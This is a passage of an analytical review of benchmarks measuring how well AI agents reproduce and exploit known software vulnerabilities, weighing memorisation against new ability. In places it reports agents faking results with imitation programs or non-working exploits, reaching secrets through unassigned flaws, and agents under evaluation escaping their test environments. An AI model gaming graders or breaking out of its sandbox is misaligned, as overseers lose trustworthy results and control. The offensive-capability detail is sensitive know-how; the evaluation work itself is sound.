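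To test how much of that material CVE-GENIE needed, Ullah and colleagues removed parts of the record for 15 flaws it had reproduced reliably with full information. It reproduced 11 without the advisory and its PoC, ten without the patch, and nine with only the description. These were easy cases by design, so the 60% success rate with descriptions alone would probably be lower for flaws in general. In a separate case study on a Python package called sqlparse, the agents had no advisory but worked out the PoC from a regression test that the maintainers had included with the fix and that a real attacker would also have.

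The paper also says that 231 of the 428 reproduced flaws had no public PoC, which would mean that CVE-GENIE did better without a PoC than with one. But for the 25 most common types of flaw, the success rate was 56% with a PoC and 43% without. The team may have swapped the numbers of reproduced flaws with and without a PoC. If 231 did have one, the overall success rates would be about 54% with a PoC and 48% without, which fits the rates for the common types much better.

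The results depended heavily on the harness. When the team gave the whole job to a single agent running o3, it reproduced none of the 15 easy flaws. Without the critics and other feedback, the system reproduced five. The critics were partly meant to catch cheating, because in trials some models built a simplified imitation of a program they could not install, or made up an exploit that did not work. People chose the models, wrote the instructions and checked the trial runs by hand, but in the main test AI agents did the work and judged it. The researchers analysed only 50 of the 428 successes by hand, so the 51% success rate is less certain than a score from a grader written by people.

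Many of CVE-GENIE's "exploits" also only trigger a flaw. The one for sqlparse, for example, crashes the program. The system reproduced 73% of the flaws in software libraries, 45% in web applications and 18% in desktop programs. The last two rates were lower partly because its agents could type commands but could not use a graphical interface. Installing the software was often the hardest part. In a trial on 60 flaws, the best model set up 32 of the programs, and the agents produced valid exploits for 16 of those. An attacker would not have to install the target, although most would want a copy to practise on.

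### Later scores

The 2025 scores are now largely out of date. Later progress is easiest to follow on CyberGym, because AI developers adopted it as a standard test. The best score on the full set in the original paper was 17.9%. A web page on Anthropic's results, also titled *CyberGym*, gives 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, 67% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 83% for Claude Mythos Preview on the full set, with one attempt per task. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 81.8%.

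Some of the rise could come from memory. The newest flaws in the set date from April 2025, so a model trained on later text may have read about all of them, and Wang and colleagues have put the benchmark's data online. But earlier models did not benefit much from the chance to read about a flaw. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced only 12% of the 1,419 flaws disclosed before its training cutoff. Better reasoning and more persistent agents probably explain most of the improvement.

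The strongest models now score above 80% on CyberGym, so it no longer separates them well, and researchers have moved on to harder tasks. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find a flaw, write a PoC and repair the code, using 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects. ExploitGym tests exploitation, which CyberGym left out.

The newest models are improving quickly on harder tests too. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that have a security objective but no planted flaw or set route to the goal. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, up from Sol's 14%, and 39% of the hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

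## How a test tells new ability from memory

The before-and-after comparisons so far include GPT-4's nine successes on 11 newer flaws and the larger sets in CyberGym and BountyBench. They all assume that a model can't have learned in training about a flaw disclosed after its cutoff. But the dates are often less certain than they look, and success on a newer flaw can mean several things.

### What "generalisation" can mean

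Researchers say a model generalises when it succeeds on something that differs from its training examples. A vulnerability can differ from those examples a little or a lot.

The smallest step beyond memory is a new instance of a familiar kind of flaw, in software the model already knows. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents KEX-bench, a set of 40 flaws in the Linux and Windows kernels. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls memory and hardware. Only one of the Linux flaws has a CVE number from 2025. It is in the code that schedules network traffic and is a "use-after-free", in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. The set also contains three use-after-free flaws from 2023 in the same part of the kernel. A model that had read about those three would find the new one easier to exploit.

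A larger step is exploiting a familiar kind of flaw in unfamiliar software. Many web applications have failed to check whether a user owns the record they are trying to delete. If a company's private billing system had the same flaw, a model would recognise the type of mistake but would have to work out how that system handles users and records before exploiting it.

The largest step is a new kind of flaw, for which no earlier write-up describes the method.

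A date test can show the smallest step, which is exploiting a new flaw of a familiar kind in familiar software. It reveals little about how a model handles unfamiliar software, because new flaws keep turning up in old programs. The Linux kernel, Firefox and WordPress have all been public for more than 20 years, and models have probably read much of their code. To test a model on unfamiliar software, researchers need new or private programs, or they have to disguise familiar ones. New kinds of flaw are also too rare for a date test to cover. All 40 flaws in KEX-bench fall into eight categories of the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of the kinds of mistake that cause vulnerabilities. The smallest step still matters to defenders, since many of the flaws they have to patch are new instances of familiar kinds.

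### Problems with the dates

Testers often date a flaw by its CVE record, which is easy to look up but can appear long after the fix. This may have happened with the Astropy flaw in the 2024 test. If the maintainers released its fix before GPT-4's cutoff, the flaw belongs with the older ones, and the agent's score on newer flaws drops from 9 out of 11 to 8 out of 10. The safest date is therefore that of the flaw's earliest public trace, such as a code change, bug report or conference talk.

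The model's cutoff can be just as uncertain. Jang and colleagues found an exact cutoff day for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (31 August 2025), only a month for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (May 2025), and no date from the developer for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. They counted a flaw published on the cutoff day as old. Where they had only a month, they left out flaws published in that month, and they left Kimi K2.5 out of the comparison. These rules can't correct a wrong date. A developer may also train a model further on later text without changing the stated cutoff.

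Writing about a flaw builds up over time, so a model may know almost as little about flaws disclosed just before its cutoff as about those disclosed after it. It may have seen dozens of articles and several exploits for a flaw disclosed two years before the cutoff, but only one short advisory for a flaw disclosed the week before. A test that compares success on flaws from before and after the cutoff may therefore understate the effect of memory, even if its dates are exact. Testers can reduce this problem by leaving out flaws disclosed in the last few months before the cutoff.

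### KEX-bench: 16 results on three flaws

KEX-bench shows how little data may remain after testers sort vulnerabilities by date. Its 45 tasks each require one building block of a kernel exploit, such as writing a chosen value to a chosen place in memory. The agent works in an isolated virtual machine with web search switched off and can make at most 200 tool calls on Linux or 300 on Windows. It receives a description of the flaw and the patch. In a second version of each task, it also receives a working PoC.

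Jang and colleagues tested 11 pairings of a model with an agent program. Without a proof of concept (PoC), the strongest pairing, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, solved 14 of 25 Linux tasks and one of 20 Windows tasks. With a PoC, it solved 23 of the Linux tasks and eight of the Windows tasks.

Only three of the 40 flaws became public after the training cutoff of any model whose cutoff is known. The table groups the pairings by cutoff and totals their results without a PoC across all tasks, regardless of age.

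| Models | Cutoff | Pairings | Post-cutoff flaws | Post-cutoff results | Tasks of any age solved without a PoC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.3-Codex | 31 August 2025 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 11 of 180 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | May 2025 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 26 of 135 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 of 90 |
| Gemma 4 31B | January 2025 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 of 45 |

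This gives 16 post-cutoff results, but they are not independent. Ten involve the newest flaw, which is in Windows, and the other two flaws account for three each. The difficulty of the Windows flaw can therefore decide most of the score, which is at least ten out of 16 if every agent exploits it and at most six if none does. The pairings of model and agent program also overlap, since three of the models appear in two programs each.

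A standard formula estimates how many independent results such a set is worth. If there are m results on each flaw, n results in total, and a correlation of ρ between results on the same flaw, the effective number is

n / (1 + ρ(Σm²/n − 1)).

Here Σm² is 10² + 3² + 3² = 118, so the formula gives 16 / (1 + 6.375ρ). The equivalent number of independent results falls from 16 with no correlation to about 2.2 with perfect correlation.

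The team's repeated runs give a rough estimate of the correlation, ρ. They ran GPT-5.4 five more times on the 20 Windows tasks, with a PoC, and it succeeded in 24 of the 100 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the model should have solved about 15 of the 20 tasks at least once. It solved only seven, mostly the same ones each time. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 17% to 31% if the five runs are treated as the sample, and 9% to 41% if the tasks are. The wider interval implies a ρ of about 0.66. At that value, the 16 post-cutoff results provide about as much information as three independent ones. The equivalent number of independent results may be somewhat higher, because different models probably agree less often than repeated runs of one model do.

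Jang and colleagues did not calculate a post-cutoff success rate, for this reason and because the newer tasks differ from the older ones. Their other figures show that the rate would have been zero without a PoC. In that setting, the agents solved only two of the Windows flaws, one with a CVE number from 2023 and the other with one from 2024, and the three pairings tested on the newer Linux flaw solved no Linux tasks.

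Zero successes out of 16 would be expected whether or not the agents depended on memory. Nine of the results come from Haiku and Gemma, which solved no tasks of any age without a PoC. The other seven are all on the same Windows flaw, and those seven pairings solved only three of their 140 Windows tasks. At that rate, seven attempts would produce 0.15 successes on average.

The mix of tasks would distort the comparison even for a strong agent, because 13 of the 16 results are on Windows, where every agent did badly without a PoC. Opus 4.6 solved 33% of all 45 tasks without a PoC. If it kept the same success rates on Linux and Windows but had 13 Windows tasks for every three Linux tasks, its score would drop to about 15%. The change in task mix would cause that whole drop, but a reader might attribute it to memory.

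### PentestEval: memory has little to add

Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) also compared models on flaws from before and after their training cutoffs in *PentestEval*, and reported no consistent advantage on the older ones. Their benchmark covers 12 vulnerable systems, most of them web applications, and splits an attack into stages in which the model finds possible weaknesses, rules out those that don't apply, chooses which to attack next, and writes and corrects an exploit. They tested nine models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.7, on 346 tasks.

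This is only weak evidence that models don't rely on memory, because the tasks gave them most of the information they could have remembered. A model received the details of the flaw when it had to write an exploit. To find weaknesses, it wrote search queries, which a program ran on the web. The scores were also low, with 26% of the exploits working on average, so a difference would be harder to detect.

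One of the 12 systems contained a zero-day with no public documentation, and all nine models failed to identify it. They were searching the web for weaknesses, so they could not have found a flaw that nobody had written about. In a later experiment, the team gave an automated pipeline running GPT-4o a list of weaknesses compiled by experts, who also chose what it should attack next. The pipeline completed the attack on that system. This is only one flaw, and the experts' list came with sample exploits. Still, the result suggests that the models struggled to learn that the flaw existed, since even an old model could attack the system once it had that information.

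### Controls other than dates

Testers can also design the task so that memory or a web search helps less. Each control addresses a different way an agent could get the answer.

Running the test without internet access answers Rohlf's objection that an agent could look up the exploit, whatever its training cutoff, but it doesn't change what the model learned in training. Testers also have to check that the agent can't get around the restriction, because in July 2026 agents under evaluation reached systems outside their test environment.

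**A test can use a secret that changes with each run.** In KEX-bench's Windows tasks, the grader picks a new value and a new memory address for every task, and the agent must write that exact value to that exact address. An agent can't pass by repeating a finished exploit that contains an old address, or by claiming success. Jang and colleagues replayed outdated Linux exploits six times, and the grader rejected every attempt.

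However, a model that remembers how a published exploit works can still adapt it to the new address. The tasks with a PoC give some idea of how much that would help, because the agent sees what a model with perfect recall of the PoC would know. Across all pairings, the success rate rose from 7.5% without a PoC to 22.8% with one. Agents given a PoC still failed more than three quarters of the time, so even a model that had memorised one would have had a good deal left to work out.

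**The exploit must fail on a patched copy of the program.** This check, which CyberGym and BountyBench also used, makes a date test more reliable, though it doesn't tell ability from memory directly. Without it, an agent facing a program with a new flaw might break in through an old one it had read about, and the grader would count this as a success on the new flaw.

If nobody has published anything about a flaw, neither training data nor the web can contain an account of it. In *MobileCyBench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested five agents on 13 Android apps without telling them what flaws to look for. To grade the attacks, the team wrote 495 "probes", small programs that check after an attack whether the app's security rules still hold. The usual grader would not have worked because it checks for a flaw that its author already knows.

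One of the apps is for Home Assistant, a home-automation system that can unlock the front door when the owner's phone arrives home. Only the Home Assistant app should be able to report the phone's location. One agent found that any other app on the phone could send Home Assistant a false location. The probe detected this by comparing the location on the server with the one recorded before the attack, so the probe's author did not need to know how an attacker might change the location.

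The team found 23 previously unreported vulnerabilities while building and running the benchmark, and maintainers have so far confirmed 12. They replayed exploits on patched and unpatched versions of the app to identify which flaw an agent had used, and traced the agents' successes to 19 flaws. At most one of these had a public CVE record before the study, so the agents must have exploited at least 18 previously unreported flaws.

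This is much stronger evidence against memorised exploits than any of the date comparisons. It shows that agents can find and exploit flaws without having read about them, although three flaws account for 57 of the 124 successful runs. The apps are also open source, so the models may have known the code well.

The evidence depends on the flaws being undisclosed. A flaw with no CVE record may still appear in an old bug report or forum post, and a model that read the post could seem to discover it. Testers therefore have to search the public record before they call something a discovery. They also can't reuse an undisclosed flaw for long, because once the maintainers publish a fix, the next model may learn about the flaw in training. Zhang, Huang and colleagues are holding back the agents' exploits and will release test versions of the remaining flaws only as fixes come out.

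### "Discovery or Memorization?": removing the software's name

Researchers can also keep a public flaw but disguise the software. *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this with AnonVul, a benchmark of 132 flaws in open-source software that were disclosed between January 2025 and March 2026. All are "business-logic" flaws, in which the program runs normally but fails to enforce its rules about who may do what.

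One example is a vulnerability in Graylog, a program for managing system logs. Ordinary users may create access tokens for their own accounts, but Graylog checked only whether a user was allowed to create tokens, not whose account the token was for. A user could therefore create a token for an administrator's account and act as the administrator. The server's reply looks the same for a legitimate request as for an attack, so a grader has to check who made the request and who owns the new token.

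The team renamed Graylog "operations-console", rewrote the web address involved and disguised 13 other identifying details. They left the roles, permissions and workflow unchanged, so the agent could still reason about the program's security. For every flaw in the benchmark, they confirmed that a known exploit still worked on the disguised version and failed on a patched copy. The agents had no open internet access and could not see how the grader worked.

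In the main test, six agents attacked each disguised program twice, once with the source code and once without. They had 20 minutes and $5 per attempt, and nobody told them what the flaw was. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, succeeding in 23% of its attempts. Together, the six agents found 63 of the 132 flaws at least once.

The team then restored the software's name and version for 20 of the flaws, but did not tell the agents which vulnerability to look for. The agents succeeded in 98 of 240 attempts (41%), up from 51 of 240 (21%).

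Chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain this. The team chose the 20 flaws partly by how the agents had done in the main test, and reused those results as the "disguised" score. Choosing flaws this way can bias the comparison, but a repeat would probably have lowered the score, because the agents had succeeded more often on these flaws than on the full set (21% against 15%) and unusually good results tend to move back towards the average. When the team repeated ten successes and ten failures under unchanged conditions, five successes became failures and all ten failures remained failures.

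The size of the effect is less certain, because the 240 attempts in each group involve only 20 flaws, and one flaw accounts for ten of the 47 additional successes. That flaw is in Copyparty, a file-sharing program, where the agents succeeded in two of 12 attempts with the name hidden and in all 12 with the name restored.

It is also unclear how much of the increase came from remembering flaws, because a program's name can remind a model of how the program works as well as of a specific vulnerability. With the names restored, agents openly used prior knowledge in 31% of attempts, and in 24% they referred to known or suspected vulnerabilities. In one attempt on Copyparty, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled the program's search interface before finding the flaw. Any competent attacker would use such knowledge of the software.

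Memory sometimes hurt performance. On Gitea, a program for hosting code, Kimi K2.6 recalled several old vulnerabilities and spent its attempt on them instead of looking for the flaw under test. In all, 17 attempts changed from success to failure when the team restored the hidden program names, while 64 changed from failure to success.

The disguised score better measures how well an agent can find a flaw by studying an unfamiliar program. The score with names is a better measure of the threat, because a real attacker nearly always knows which program they are attacking. Neither score measures how well an agent can exploit a flaw after reading its advisory, because the agents in AnonVul had to find the flaw first.

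AnonVul could also help separate the two kinds of memory. According to the cutoffs that Jang and colleagues collected, Sonnet 4.6's training data ends in May 2025 and GPT-5.4's in August 2025. Both dates fall within AnonVul's collection period, so the benchmark can include flaws disclosed before and after each model's cutoff. If restoring the name helps much more on the earlier flaws, the model probably remembers the flaws themselves, but if it helps equally on both, the model is more likely just familiar with the software.

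### What a sound test would look like

A sound date test would use flaws dated by their earliest public trace and leave out those dated close to the model's cutoff. The older and newer flaws should be similar in kind, platform and type of software, and the agent should receive the same kinds of material for each. Testers would block internet access, change the secret on every run, and require the exploit to fail on a patched copy. They would also set the rules for sorting and scoring the flaws before seeing any results.

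The harness also has to stay the same. In KEX-bench, Sonnet 4.6 solved 19 of the 25 Linux tasks in Claude Code when it had a PoC, but only 10 in OpenCode, an open-source agent program, with the same instructions and tools. If testers used one program for the older flaws and the other for the newer ones, they could easily mistake this gap for an effect of memory.

Refusals should be counted separately. Claude Opus 5 refused in 42% of its runs in MobileCyBench, and GPT-6 Astra refused all 20 of its attempts in an additional AnonVul test. If a model's safeguards react more strongly to well-known vulnerabilities, older flaws will look harder to exploit than they are, which will hide some of the benefit of memory.

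Even after careful matching, the newer flaws may be harder or easier than the older ones. Testers can correct for this by running two models with different cutoffs on the same flaws. Suppose model A's training data ends in May and model B's in August. Flaws disclosed in June and July are new only to A, while those from September onwards are new to both. If B beats A by 15 percentage points on the June and July flaws but by only 10 on the later ones, memory probably accounts for about 5 points of B's lead on the earlier set. This assumes that, apart from memory, B's advantage over A is the same on both sets. The comparison uses four success rates instead of two, so it needs more flaws unless the two models mostly succeed and fail on the same ones.

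For the simpler comparison of one model on older and newer flaws, a common rule is to use enough flaws to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. If the success rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of flaws needed in each group is about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

| Success on older flaws | Success on newer flaws | Flaws needed in each group |
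| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 30% | 40 |
| 60% | 40% | 95 |
| 60% | 50% | 385 |
| 12% | 8% | 880 |

The last row roughly matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results in CyberGym, if a third of the model's successes on older flaws came from memory. CyberGym had only 88 flaws disclosed after that model's training cutoff.

These numbers refer to different flaws, each attempted once. Repeated attempts at the same flaw add much less information than attempts at new ones. If results on the same flaw have a correlation of 0.66, as estimated from KEX-bench's Windows runs, five attempts at one flaw provide about as much information as 1.4 attempts at separate flaws.

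A test that could detect a fall from 60% to 40% is feasible. It needs 190 flaws in all, and AnonVul already has 132 from a 14-month period. Most of the work would be preparing the flaws, which would take 950 to 4,560 hours at the 5 to 24 hours per flaw that CVE-Bench required. Automated preparation like CVE-GENIE's could reduce this, but people would still have to check that each flaw works, that the patch stops it and that its date is right.

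## May and June 2026: from patch to exploit in hours

Earlier tests were limited. GPT-4's successes in 2024 were mostly on simple web flaws, CyberGym required only a crash, and KEX-bench had only three flaws from after any model's cutoff. Two studies from 2026 tested harder exploits. *ExploitGym*, released in May, has 898 tasks that test whether an agent can turn a crash into a working exploit. In June, Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic tested the whole process from patch to exploit, on flaws that vendors had fixed a few months earlier.

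### From a crash to control

A PoC for the Larch flaw only has to crash the library, while an exploit has to control what the faulty write does. Controlling the write is hard partly because modern systems place a program's memory at random positions each time it starts, so the attacker often needs a way to read memory before writing to it. Browsers also have a sandbox, which confines a web page's code even after it has corrupted some memory.

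Security researchers use the term "primitives" for intermediate abilities such as reading from or writing to any chosen memory address. An exploit needs several of them in sequence, and an attacker who lacks one may only be able to crash the target.

ExploitBench, a benchmark by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far models get along this path. It uses 41 old flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and checks for 16 abilities, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) reports that every model could reach or trigger the flaws. Only models from Claude Opus 4.6 onwards built any exploit primitives inside V8's sandbox, and only Claude Mythos Preview could reliably escape it. Mythos Preview gained full control on 21 of the 41 flaws.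 No other model did so in the benchmark's own harness, though one did on two flaws with a proprietary harness.

A case from *ExploitGym* shows how far a PoC can be from an exploit. GPT-5.4 received five lines of JavaScript that crashed only a debugging version of V8, which has extra internal checks. On the ordinary version, they produced a harmless error message. The agent worked out the cause of the crash and changed the input until V8 read memory it should not have. It then found a way to read memory at any address, and finally to run a program. *ExploitGym* ran this test with several of V8's normal defences switched off. With those defences on, GPT-5.4 could no longer run code.

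### ExploitGym: 898 crashes

Academics at four institutions designed ExploitGym. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback, arranged access to their models and helped run some of the tests. Of the 898 tasks, 520 come from ordinary programs such as the video tool FFmpeg, 185 from V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel.

The agent received the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. By default, the team withheld the patch. The agent had one attempt of up to two hours and could use the internet only to install standard software. To succeed, it had to obtain a secret that only unauthorised code could reach. A second AI agent, acting as judge, also had to confirm from the log that the first had used the assigned flaw.

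The main test ran with the usual defences off. The team then repeated every successful task with the defences on, and the last column shows how many still succeeded.

| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Total (898) | Still successful with defences on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 21 |
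| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Mythos Preview exploited 21% of the V8 flaws and 21% of the flaws in ordinary programs. By this measure, V8 was not much harder for the strongest models, although the team describes it that way. Mythos Preview did much worse on the kernel, where it exploited 6% of the flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 11%.

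The best total is 17% of the 898 tasks, but nobody knows how many of the flaws are exploitable. All the runs together, including some with a six-hour limit, exploited 239 tasks, so at least 27% are exploitable. In the longer runs, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still producing new exploits well after two hours. Opus 4.7 scored below its predecessor partly because it often concluded early that a flaw was not exploitable and stopped. GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per task, or about $259 per successful exploit, counting failures.

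Agents often reached the secret through the wrong flaw. Mythos Preview obtained it on 226 tasks, but on 69 of them it used a different vulnerability, usually an easier one it found nearby. GPT-5.5 did this on 90 of its 210. The scores therefore depend on how reliably the judge rejects these exploits. The team checked two judges against human labels on 58 runs. The GPT-5.5 judge matched the labels every time, while the Claude judge accepted two of the 28 exploits that had used an unrelated flaw. Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 tests itself and used only the Claude judge. At that error rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would have used the wrong flaw, which would not change the ranking.

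Mythos Preview may also have had slightly more help. *ExploitGym* reports that the model worked with an extra file of instructions, but Cheng and colleagues write that all models had identical prompts.

The paper has little information on disclosure dates. The V8 flaws all come from reports filed after 2024, and many of the flaws in ordinary programs come from CyberGym, whose newest flaws date from April 2025. The team identifies only one flaw as newer than a model's cutoff. It became known in October 2025, and GPT-5.4 exploited it in the case above. The team did not compare success on older and newer flaws.

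ExploitGym argues that contamination is less of a concern because complete exploits for most of the flaws are not widely available. This argument is weaker for the kernel tasks, because some come from kernelCTF, a Google programme whose entries include working exploits and detailed write-ups. The judges had instructions to reject copies of public exploits, but the human check covered only whether an exploit used the right flaw. ExploitGym is therefore good evidence that agents can complete the hardest step, but weak evidence that they can do so on flaws they have never read about.

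### Anthropic's test on Firefox patches

Xiao and colleagues tested an agent on 18 flaws in SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engine of the Firefox browser. Mozilla shipped the fixes in Firefox 148 and 149, on 24 February and 24 March 2026. The agent started from the source code change that fixed each flaw, without the advisory or internet access. The test versions of the engine included a tool that detects memory errors as they happen, so errors that might otherwise go unnoticed would cause a crash.

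Six Anthropic models each had three trials per flaw, with three million tokens per trial. Mythos Preview produced PoCs for 14 of the 18 flaws. The first was ready in about 12 minutes, 13 were ready within 40 minutes, and all 14 were ready in roughly three hours. Opus 4.8 produced 11, in about twice the time Mythos Preview took for its first 13. The older Opus 4.5 produced two. These times are based on the fastest successful trial for each flaw.

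The team then tested the reliability of the three best models by running each one 50 times on each flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded in all 50 trials on seven flaws. Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on only one.

The exploit stage started from these PoCs, with another three million tokens per trial. Mythos Preview wrote its first exploit in just under an hour, including the time spent on the PoC, and had written eight after roughly 12 hours. Opus 4.8 wrote two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote one each, and the other two models wrote none.

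An exploit counted only if it read a random secret from a file that JavaScript code cannot normally open, and only if it failed to do so on the patched version.

### The same test on Windows

All 21 Windows flaws are in the kernel, and each lets a user with limited rights gain more. The agent worked without source code, and each model again had three trials per flaw.

Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each crashed the system through 13 of the flaws, Opus 4.8 through 15, and Mythos Preview through 18. Mythos Preview's first crash came after 31 minutes and all 18 came within six hours, for about $2,200 in usage fees. It was the only model to gain full control of the machine, which it did through eight of the flaws for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. SecurityWeek reported that all eight came within 18 hours. These times exclude the roughly two hours the team had already spent reconstructing and comparing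 the code for all the files.

To grade a result, the team recompiled the agent's code and ran it from a limited account on a fresh machine. For a full exploit, a program checked which account was in control before and after. The check used a one-time code so that the agent could not pass by printing the expected answer. A second AI agent then read the log and the code, ran the exploit again and looked for tampering.

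This second agent also decided whether the exploit had used the assigned flaw. For Firefox, a run on the patched version determined this mechanically, but Xiao and colleagues describe no such run for Windows. The check matters because in ExploitGym, Mythos Preview captured 31% of its secrets through a flaw other than the assigned one.

### Why the gap between models widens

Mythos Preview was only slightly ahead of Opus 4.8 at producing crashes, but far ahead at exploiting them.

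| | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firefox PoCs (of 18) | 14 | 11 |
| Firefox exploits | 8 | 2 |
| Share of Firefox PoCs that became exploits | 57% | 18% |
| Windows PoCs (of 21) | 18 | 15 |
| Windows exploits | 8 | 0 |
| Share of Windows PoCs that became exploits | 44% | 0% |

The differences in PoCs are small enough to be due to chance, but the difference in Windows exploits is too large for that. Eight Windows flaws were exploited by only one of the two models, and it was the same model each time. If the models were equally good, the probability of that would be 1 in 128.

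One would expect a gap like this if an exploit needs many steps and each must work. Suppose one model completes each step 90% of the time and another 70%. On a one-step task, the first model succeeds 1.3 times as often. On a six-step task, it succeeds 53% of the time and the second model 12%, more than four times as often. Opus 4.8's failures on Windows are consistent with this explanation. In several trials it could read and write any address in the kernel and had located the kernel in memory, but it could not combine these to take control of the machine.

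A test that stops at the crash can therefore make two models look alike when one is much more dangerous. The Stack's *Anthropic warns LLMs can crank out N-day exploits cheap and fast* reported that Mythos Preview had developed exploits for 18 of the Windows flaws, the first in 31 minutes, but those figures are for crashes. In Anthropic's own conclusion, Xiao and colleagues write that one person can now turn a month of patches into working exploits "in a single afternoon", but that is about how long the Windows crashes took. The exploits took 12 hours on Firefox and up to 18 on Windows.

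Microsoft rates flaws by how likely attackers are to exploit them. It had rated 14 of the 21 flaws "Exploitation Less Likely" or "Exploitation Unlikely", and Mythos Preview produced PoCs for 13 of those. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the ratings, which reflect what human researchers can do, may need to change. But a PoC that only causes a crash does not contradict a low exploitation rating. Xiao and colleagues mention only one full exploit among the 14, for a flaw in the "Unlikely" group, which is striking but cannot show whether the ratings are wrong in general.

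### Whether the flaws were new to the models

Xiao and colleagues state that the Windows flaws date from after the knowledge cutoff of every model they tested, but they don't say this about the Firefox flaws. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) nevertheless applied the claim to both sets.

Even so, the Firefox flaws were probably new to Mythos Preview. Cheng and colleagues included that model in their May tests and reported that no model they used had a cutoff later than 1 January 2026. Firefox 148 was released 54 days after that date. The median wait for these patches was 19 days, so at least half of the fixes must have become public on 5 February or later. A few of the others could predate the cutoff, since the study does not date them individually.

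The Windows dates are more certain. According to The Decoder, Microsoft patched the flaws in its January and February monthly updates, which came out on 13 January and 10 February. Because the Windows source code is not public, the model could not have read the fix in a repository weeks before the update, as it could have with an open-source project. But the January flaws became public less than two weeks after 1 January, so the claim depends on the stated cutoffs being accurate.

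The agents also had no internet access, so they could not look up an exploit. That possibility was Rohlf's main objection to the 2024 test. Mythos Preview's eight Windows exploits are therefore much better evidence of new ability than GPT-4's nine successes. Its success rate was 38% (eight of 21), but with so few flaws, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 21% to 59%.

The study had no matched set of older flaws, so it cannot show how much better the models do on flaws they have read about. It also tested only new flaws of familiar kinds in well-known software, which is the smallest step beyond what the models could remember from training.

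Cheng and colleagues provide some evidence from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. They tested models on 12 contracts that real attackers had exploited after 1 January 2026. The agent received no patch and had to find the flaw itself. In simulation, with eight attempts at each contract, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million. The next best model took about $20 million. In an earlier round by Xiao, Killian and colleagues, also limited to contracts exploited after the models' cutoffs, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 produced exploits worth $4.6 million. The dollar totals depend heavily on which contracts are in the set, so the 12 out of 12 is the more useful result.

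### What a real attacker would still need

Anthropic tested its own models, and it has an interest in showing both that they are powerful and that it takes the danger seriously. Mechanical grading leaves less room for error, particularly on Firefox. But outsiders could not freely repeat the test, because Anthropic had released Mythos Preview only through a controlled programme called Project Glasswing.

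Most attackers could not use it either. The publicly available models managed at most two of the Firefox exploits and none of the Windows ones, even with their safeguards off. With safeguards on, they may manage less. When ExploitGym tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's standard filters turned back on, the filters blocked every exploit attempt made with ordinary prompts, 88% of them before the agent had run a command. The Firefox and Windows tests therefore measure what the models can do, which is reasonable for a developer to test, but they are weaker evidence of what an outsider could have made the models do in June 2026.

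The targets were also easier than a complete system. The Firefox exploits ran against SpiderMonkey on its own. In the real browser, an attacker who takes over the engine still has to escape the sandbox to reach the rest of the computer. The Windows flaws are useful only to someone who can already run programs on the machine. A browser exploit could provide that access, but the team did not try to combine the two.

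Xiao and colleagues point out that Mythos Preview's first Firefox exploit would have been ready 18 days before the patched version reached users. This assumes an attacker who already knows which change to study. The team picked out the security fixes and gave the agent Mozilla's severity rating for each, whereas a real attacker watching the public code would first have to find the serious fix among many routine changes. The agent also had a build from the release that contained the fix. That build did not exist yet during those 18 days, although an attacker could have compiled one from the source. The study's times exclude these extra steps, which might not take long. The Windows test is more realistic in this respect, since the agent received only what Microsoft publishes on the day of the update.

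The claim that an operator would need "no specialized expertise" also goes beyond the experiment. Experts built the harness, prepared the Windows files and checked the results, and no beginner took part. Any criminal group with such a harness and access to the model could have produced the Windows exploits for a few thousand dollars.

### Later models

Other teams' tests support the main finding, though none described here repeats it exactly. ExploitBench is the closest to the Firefox test because it also gives the agent the patch. Mythos Preview exploited 51% of the flaws in ExploitBench, compared with 44% in the Firefox test. Anthropic also ran the ExploitBench tests, but the benchmark's creators verified the results. OpenAI later reported that its GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing about a third as much text.

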